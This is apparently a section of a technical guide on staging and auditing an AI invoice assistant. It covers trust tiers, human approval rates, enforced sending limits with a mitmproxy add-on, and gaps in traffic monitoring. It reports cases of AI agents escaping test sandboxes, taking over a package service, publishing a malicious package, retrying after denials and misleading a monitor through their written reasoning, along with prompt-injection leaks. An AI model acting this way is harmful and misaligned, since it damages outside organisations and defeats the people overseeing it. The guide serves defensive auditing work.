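AWS assumes that an agent's recent behaviour predicts its future behaviour, at least until something changes, so its design is good at catching gradual decline, such as an agent that increasingly picks the wrong vendor. AWS also plants test cases with known correct answers in live traffic. Whenever somebody changes the prompt, configuration or tool definitions, the new version must pass a test suite before release, and one unauthorised tool call in any adversarial case blocks the release.

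The thresholds are too weak. Fifty actions without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, and an agent on probation has made no writes. It then needs a score of only 46 to enter the supervised tier, where it can make lower-risk writes without approval. For the invoice assistant, the drafting stage should come between these two tiers, and the assistant should complete many more actions without a failure before it acts alone.

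By contrast, under Silverlock's Agent Access Model, the design proposal from Cloudflare, an agent gets no extra authority for a good record. Each action must fit the agent's identity, its task and what it has already read during that task. Reading protected data can remove permissions for the rest of the task, and nothing can restore them during that time, not even a person's approval.

In the earlier reconciliation example, the harness withholds the payment processor's report until every control has confirmed that the processor and support routes are closed. When the agent later follows the memo's instruction to send the account history to support, the harness blocks the request. A separate network control would block a direct connection.

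The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only through a tool that takes the identifier of a stored result. The result has fixed fields for status and totals, with no free text where the agent could hide an account history. The invoice assistant could send payment confirmations the same way, by choosing an invoice and letting the harness fill in a standard message.

A policy owner can use logs of past behaviour to widen or narrow permissions for future tasks, but the logs are only a limited guide. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, so repeated refusals alone are a poor reason to allow it. It also warns that an unused permission may be there for a rare recovery task.

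The Cloudflare design protects better against prompt injection because an attack can succeed on the first try, before any score has fallen. It is worse at showing whether the agent does its work well. An agent that confirms the wrong payment to the right vendor could stay within every limit, but AWS's accuracy score might reveal the problem. Neither design would reliably catch a tool server that secretly copies messages through an approved mail service, unless a control checks the final request.

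The company can combine them by using the agent's record to decide which tasks to allow and fixed limits to control each task. Neither AWS nor Silverlock reports trial results, so these strengths are inferred from the designs.

### How carefully people approve

The approval stage depends on a clerk noticing bad messages, and recent data from Anthropic suggests that people often don't. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the rates alone don't show that users were careless.

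A controlled study in the same August announcement gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so adding routine human approval would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

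Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a clerk who knows Harrow Paper may pay more attention than they did to a message going out under the company's name. Auto mode's detection rate may also be lower in other settings. In the earlier report, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

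Even so, the study gives strong reason not to rely on approval to stop errors. If the invoice assistant proposed 1,000 messages and ten were wrong, a clerk who caught errors at the testers' average rate would stop one or two of the ten.

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that require approval for every action.

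That argument is persuasive for coding, where a user can often test or undo a change. It is weaker for an accounts office, where a clerk can't interrupt an e-mail to a customer once the agent has sent it. Anthropic gives such an e-mail as its example of an irreversible action, though it estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible.

The office can make approval more useful by asking the clerk to approve only the finished message, not every lookup. The request should prominently show the recipient and amount, taken from the harness. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected some plans because they wanted the work done differently, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a whole proposal than with many small ones.

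The auditor can also measure the clerk's attention by planting an error, such as another vendor's address, in about one draft in 20. The harness would discard these drafts even if the clerk approved them. The clerk should know that some drafts are tests, but not which ones. If the clerk misses several of the errors, their approvals aren't good evidence for letting the agent act alone.

AWS caps its safety score based on how often operators reject actions, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. If an inattentive operator approves nearly everything, the cap has almost no effect.

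Product settings can end the approval stage by accident. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes an approval prompt with an option to always allow an action, so one click can give the agent authority that was supposed to require hundreds of clean runs. Mistral recommends keeping external tools on "ask". Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The auditor should therefore check the approval setting before each test and after every update.

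### Acting alone within limits

For the last stage, the company might set these limits:

| Action | Limit when the assistant acts alone |
|---|---|
| E-mail a payment status | Only to the address on the vendor's record; standard wording; 20 messages a day; ten-minute delay before sending |
| Add a memo to an invoice | Only for invoices under $500; 50 a day; the harness saves the old memo first |
| Change a vendor's e-mail address or bank details | Not allowed |
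| Make a payment | Not allowed |

The delay gives the clerk time to cancel a message. Saving the old memo makes the edit reversible. The ban on editing e-mail addresses stops the assistant from getting around the recipient limit by adding a new address to a vendor's record and then writing to it. To enforce the amount limit, the harness should look up the invoice total itself, because the model could supply a wrong one.

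These limits need enforcement outside both the model and the tool server. If the mail service accepts messages in JSON, a simple text format for data, a mitmproxy add-on could check recipients like this:

```python
import json
from mitmproxy import http

RECIPIENTS = {"accounts@harrow-paper.example"}

def allowed(r):
    try:
        m = json.loads(r.get_text())
        if (r.method != "POST" or r.path != "/send"
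                or set(m) != {"to", "subject", "body"}
                or m["to"] not in RECIPIENTS):
            return False
        r.text = json.dumps(m)
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False

def request(flow):
    r = flow.request
    if r.host == "mail.example" and not allowed(r):
        flow.response = http.Response.make(403, b"Outside limits")
```

The add-on blocks any message with an extra field, so it would have stopped the BCC copies if the mail service had used this format. It also blocks anything it can't read. Rewriting `r.text` ensures that the mail service receives the same fields the proxy checked. The read-only add-on described earlier would need an exception for `/send`. If the mail tool rejects the proxy's certificate, this check can't work, and the company should choose another tool before letting the assistant send mail on its own.

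The auditor then tests each limit with a message that falls just outside it: one to an unknown recipient, one with a BCC field, a twenty-first message and a memo on a $501 invoice. All four must fail, and a valid message must still arrive in the auditor's test mailbox. Once the assistant is working alone, somebody should compare the mail service's delivery log with the recorded tool calls every day and read a random sample of the messages in full. If a recipient appears in the log but not in the matching call, the company should switch off sending immediately and investigate the tool server before using it again.

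## What traffic monitoring cannot show

The auditor's traffic capture stops at the edge of the company's network, so evidence of what happened beyond it has to come from someone else's records, such as the mail service's delivery log. Even inside the network, a capture doesn't show why the agent sent something, and it provides no protection until a person reads it.

### Tools on the provider's machines

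Traffic from provider-run tools such as web search never crosses the company's network. According to Symfony's *OpenAI Server Tools*, OpenAI's servers can also run file search and a code interpreter, and call remote MCP servers.

The proxy can't record these connections, but it can record signs of them. The harness's request to the model lists every available tool, including the provider's, so the auditor can spot a server tool before it runs. One such entry is `web_search_20260318`, which Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists as a server tool. After a call, Anthropic's response contains a `server_tool_use` block with an identifier that begins with `srvtoolu_`. In an OpenAI example, the request contains the remote MCP server's address and sets `require_approval` to `never`. The auditor should put such an address on the expected-traffic list, even though the company's network will never connect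 to it.

The response shows what the model searched for, so an auditor can notice a search that contains a vendor's bank details. It doesn't show everything the provider's machines sent, or to whom. For that, the auditor has to ask for the provider's logs. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, which covers apps that connect its enterprise products to other services, describes a compliance log platform and the app logs. But Obot's *ChatGPT MCP Support*, a vendor's guide, reports that only Enterprise and Edu customers get conversation-level logs through OpenAI's Compliance API. Before relying on provider-run tools, a small company should therefore check which logs its plan includes, whether they give the destination and full text of each outgoing request, and how long the provider keeps them.

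The auditor can also check page fetches independently by asking the assistant to open a page with an unusual address on a test vendor's site, then reading that site's log to see what the provider's machine sent there. This check covers only that site. If the provider offers no logs, the simplest option is to leave the provider's tools off and use a fetch tool that runs behind the proxy.

### What a tool server does next

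When `find_vendor` sends "Harrow Paper" to the online directory, the capture shows the request and the reply. The directory may then request a credit score from another firm or pass the query to an advertiser. The capture would not show either connection, because neither starts on the company's network.

Some services need such transfers to work. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, notes that plugin tools can reach user data and third-party services, and advises them to request only the permissions they need. A dishonest operator is a bigger problem. OpenAI warns that a malicious remote MCP server can take sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context, which may be far more than the arguments of one call.

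Traffic monitoring cannot show whether any tool server run by another organisation passes data on to third parties. One sign that it does is a reply containing information the service probably doesn't hold itself, such as a credit score returned by a business directory. The operator's privacy policy may also list subcontractors who receive data.

An operator can be wrong in good faith about its own machines, even if a contract names every further recipient, restricts what the operator passes on and gives the company a right to inspect the logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins during tests that ran in the environment of an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic thought the tests had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did.

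Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these practices, the test environment may by default connect only to the model's own interface, and the organisation should verify this before every evaluation. A contract with a tool provider would likewise be stronger if it specified which check the operator must run and when.

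The server's source code shows what the program could send, provided the operator runs that code. Where the licence and the service allow it, the best remedy is for the company to run the reviewed version itself, inside the agent's container, so that the server's connections pass through the proxy again. Otherwise, the operator or an independent auditor it allows in has to record traffic at the server. A small customer may not be able to demand that, but it can ask for an existing audit report and check whether it covers transfers to other companies.

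A canary e-mail address can also give some evidence. The auditor creates the address, uses it only in one invented vendor's record, and lets the tool server read that record. If an unrelated company later writes to the address, somebody passed it on. Receiving no mail is very weak evidence that nobody did.

### Permitted services with their own connections

A service that the company runs itself can also give an agent access to systems it can't reach directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They took over that service, used its connections to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

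GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over." People who write an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to ask where each entry can connect. An agent that takes over a permitted service can use that service's outside connections, even if the agent's requests to the service look routine.

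In the Docker arrangement, the recorder is such a service. It is the agent's only route out, so anyone who took it over could reach the internet, alter the capture and use the CA's private key. If the recorder also adds secret keys to requests, as in Cloudflare's design, the intruder would get those too.

GitLab recommends limiting a proxy's own outgoing connections, blocking functions that its clients never use, and raising an alert when its traffic is unusual. For the invoice assistant, the auditor can put the recorder behind a firewall that allows connections only to the listed services and keeps a separate log. A connection in the firewall's log with no matching entry in the proxy's capture needs an explanation. The agent's network should have no access to the recorder's management pages. Running `mitmdump` avoids the browser interface.

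The invoice assistant is much less likely to attempt such an attack than OpenAI's agents, which had a hacking task and ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the activity. The second firewall is still worth the modest effort because it also guards against mistakes in the proxy's rules.

### Why the agent sent something

A request contains data but not the reason for sending it. If an agent looks up the wrong vendor, it may have confused two names, followed an injected instruction or received a bad result from the directory. When several explanations fit a request, the auditor needs the agent's transcript, which records its instructions, tool calls, results and any written reasoning.

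Anthropic's break-ins show how much a transcript can add. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a test machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions wrongly told them that they had no internet access. On the network, each case would have looked like a test machine attacking a stranger's server. Anthropic found important differences in the transcripts, then reran parts of them with small changes:

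| Model | How it described what it had reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A notice that access was forbidden |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | A plain statement that the host was real, or a fresh reminder of which systems were in scope |
| Internal research model | A full replica of the internet | It realised the target was real and stopped |

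In the reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old only reduced this to 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Better evidence that the target was real would therefore have done little to prevent this attack, but a clear statement about permission might have stopped it.

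Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic reran the episode from just before the model committed to this plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without evidence that the internet was real, and in about 88% with it. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. A reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

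The research model decided to stop, but in reruns from the same point it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. An auditor who saw only the transcript in which it stopped would have had too much confidence in the agent.

A transcript can also mislead. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. By then it had shown individual tool results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

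The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. In the research model's transcript, however, the monitor noticed the attack only when it could read the model's remarks about the harm.

An auditor should therefore write down a verdict on the requests and replies before reading the model's reasoning. If the reasoning changes the verdict, the auditor should be able to point to a fact that supports the change, beyond the model's belief that it was being tested.

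The transcript may itself be incomplete or false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation of the OpenAI incident, reports small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated and some missing activity. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". An auditor can check each tool call in the transcript against a network record kept outside the agent's reach.

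According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires access to the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. A company that only uses a model can't expect all of that, but it can run simple experiments. To test whether hidden text caused the leak to Harrow Paper's site, the auditor could remove the text from a copy of the contact page and repeat the task 20 times with each version. If the agent leaks the invoice reference only when the text is present, the text is almost certainly the cause, though the experiment won't explain why the model followed it.

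An agent or a tool server can hide data in traffic that every rule permits, so the auditor may see no sign of it. A partial remedy is to give the agent access to confidential data only when the task needs it.

### Records that nobody read

Anthropic had evidence of its break-ins for months before anyone found it. The earliest of the three incidents in its July report dates from April, but Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) explains that an evaluation run is a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment that logs its actions.

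Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day, so nearly all the delay came before the search began. None of the attacked organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic reached at first hadn't noticed anything. The July report acknowledges that Anthropic and Irregular "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly."

The AI agents that Anthropic used to search the transcripts in July also missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

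Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to a second scan by Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again was a useful but fairly easy check, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

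The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that even Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August. The invoice assistant's auditor has a much smaller job and can search every record. The auditor should include runs that supposedly had no network access, because any connection in one of those runs is itself a finding.

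The July report said that real-time monitoring would have helped. The August post describes a classifier that Anthropic added to check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The August post doesn't give the sampling rate, but a 1% sample would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs involved in the four incidents.

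OpenAI had a different problem, because its staff did see warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised the package service. They took that copy of the service offline and restricted what agents could do with it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

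Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hindsight makes them easier to recognise, and staff who deal with many false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one. But the June investigation had already linked the scanning to agents misusing the package service, and pausing that run would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed.

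If the responsible teams receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that is a test against an attack OpenAI already understood.

The accounts office can use the same rule on a smaller scale. One named person reads the new hosts, refused requests and canary matches every working day, with a deputy for holidays. Either can switch the assistant off without asking a manager. After an unexplained request, the assistant stays off until somebody explains the request. Once a month, the auditor can test whether the log is really being monitored by planting a request to an unlisted host, without warning the reader, and checking whether anyone mentions it by the next day.

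### Observation and prevention

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Better logs would have shortened the attacks or revealed them sooner, but a working block would have prevented them. If the company can't undo an action, such as sending payment records to a stranger, blocking it should take priority over logging it.

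A log is still useful because people can be wrong about whether a block exists. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the network was closed, and a single connection to a public address would have shown that it was open. Records also help a company respond to the damage when a block fails. Anthropic could work out that 15 outside systems had installed the malicious package and that the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Without records, it would have had trouble knowing whom to warn.

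If outbound controls block a connection without logging it, auditors cannot see the attempt. In the OpenAI incident, one agent tried to reach the internet directly and the outbound controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service. The blocked attempt was a warning that the agent was looking for a way out, but someone had to see the warning to act on it.

What an agent does after being refused an action can also show how it responds to limits. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on the three main incidents and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during its attack. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a denial, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. If the invoice assistant keeps trying other routes after a refusal in daily use, the company should withdraw the assistant's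 access until it understands why.

Auto mode would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary exercise. A short list of denials therefore doesn't prove that the other actions were harmless.

Blocks can also leave an agent with a task it can't finish. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. In Anthropic's January incident, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also broke into another organisation's system.

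The invoice assistant therefore needs a working way to report that it can't complete a request. The impossible tasks from the read-only checklist can test this too, if the auditor also checks that the clerk receives the report and the run ends. In daily use, the company could combine blocking and recording like this:

| Traffic | Block | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted hosts and methods | Always | Every refused request in full, with an alert |
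| Payment lookups | Anything outside the test or company account | Tool call, destination and size; a random sample in full |
| Page fetches | Unsupplied addresses, and all fetches after a payment lookup | Every address in full |
| E-mails | Anything outside the limits | Every message in full, plus the mail service's delivery log |
| Provider-run tools | All, unless the company has approved a particular tool | The calls listed in the response, plus the provider's log where available |

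Keeping every lookup in full would give the reviewer more to search, but it would also create another copy of the company's payment records to protect. The refused requests should be few enough for someone to read them all.
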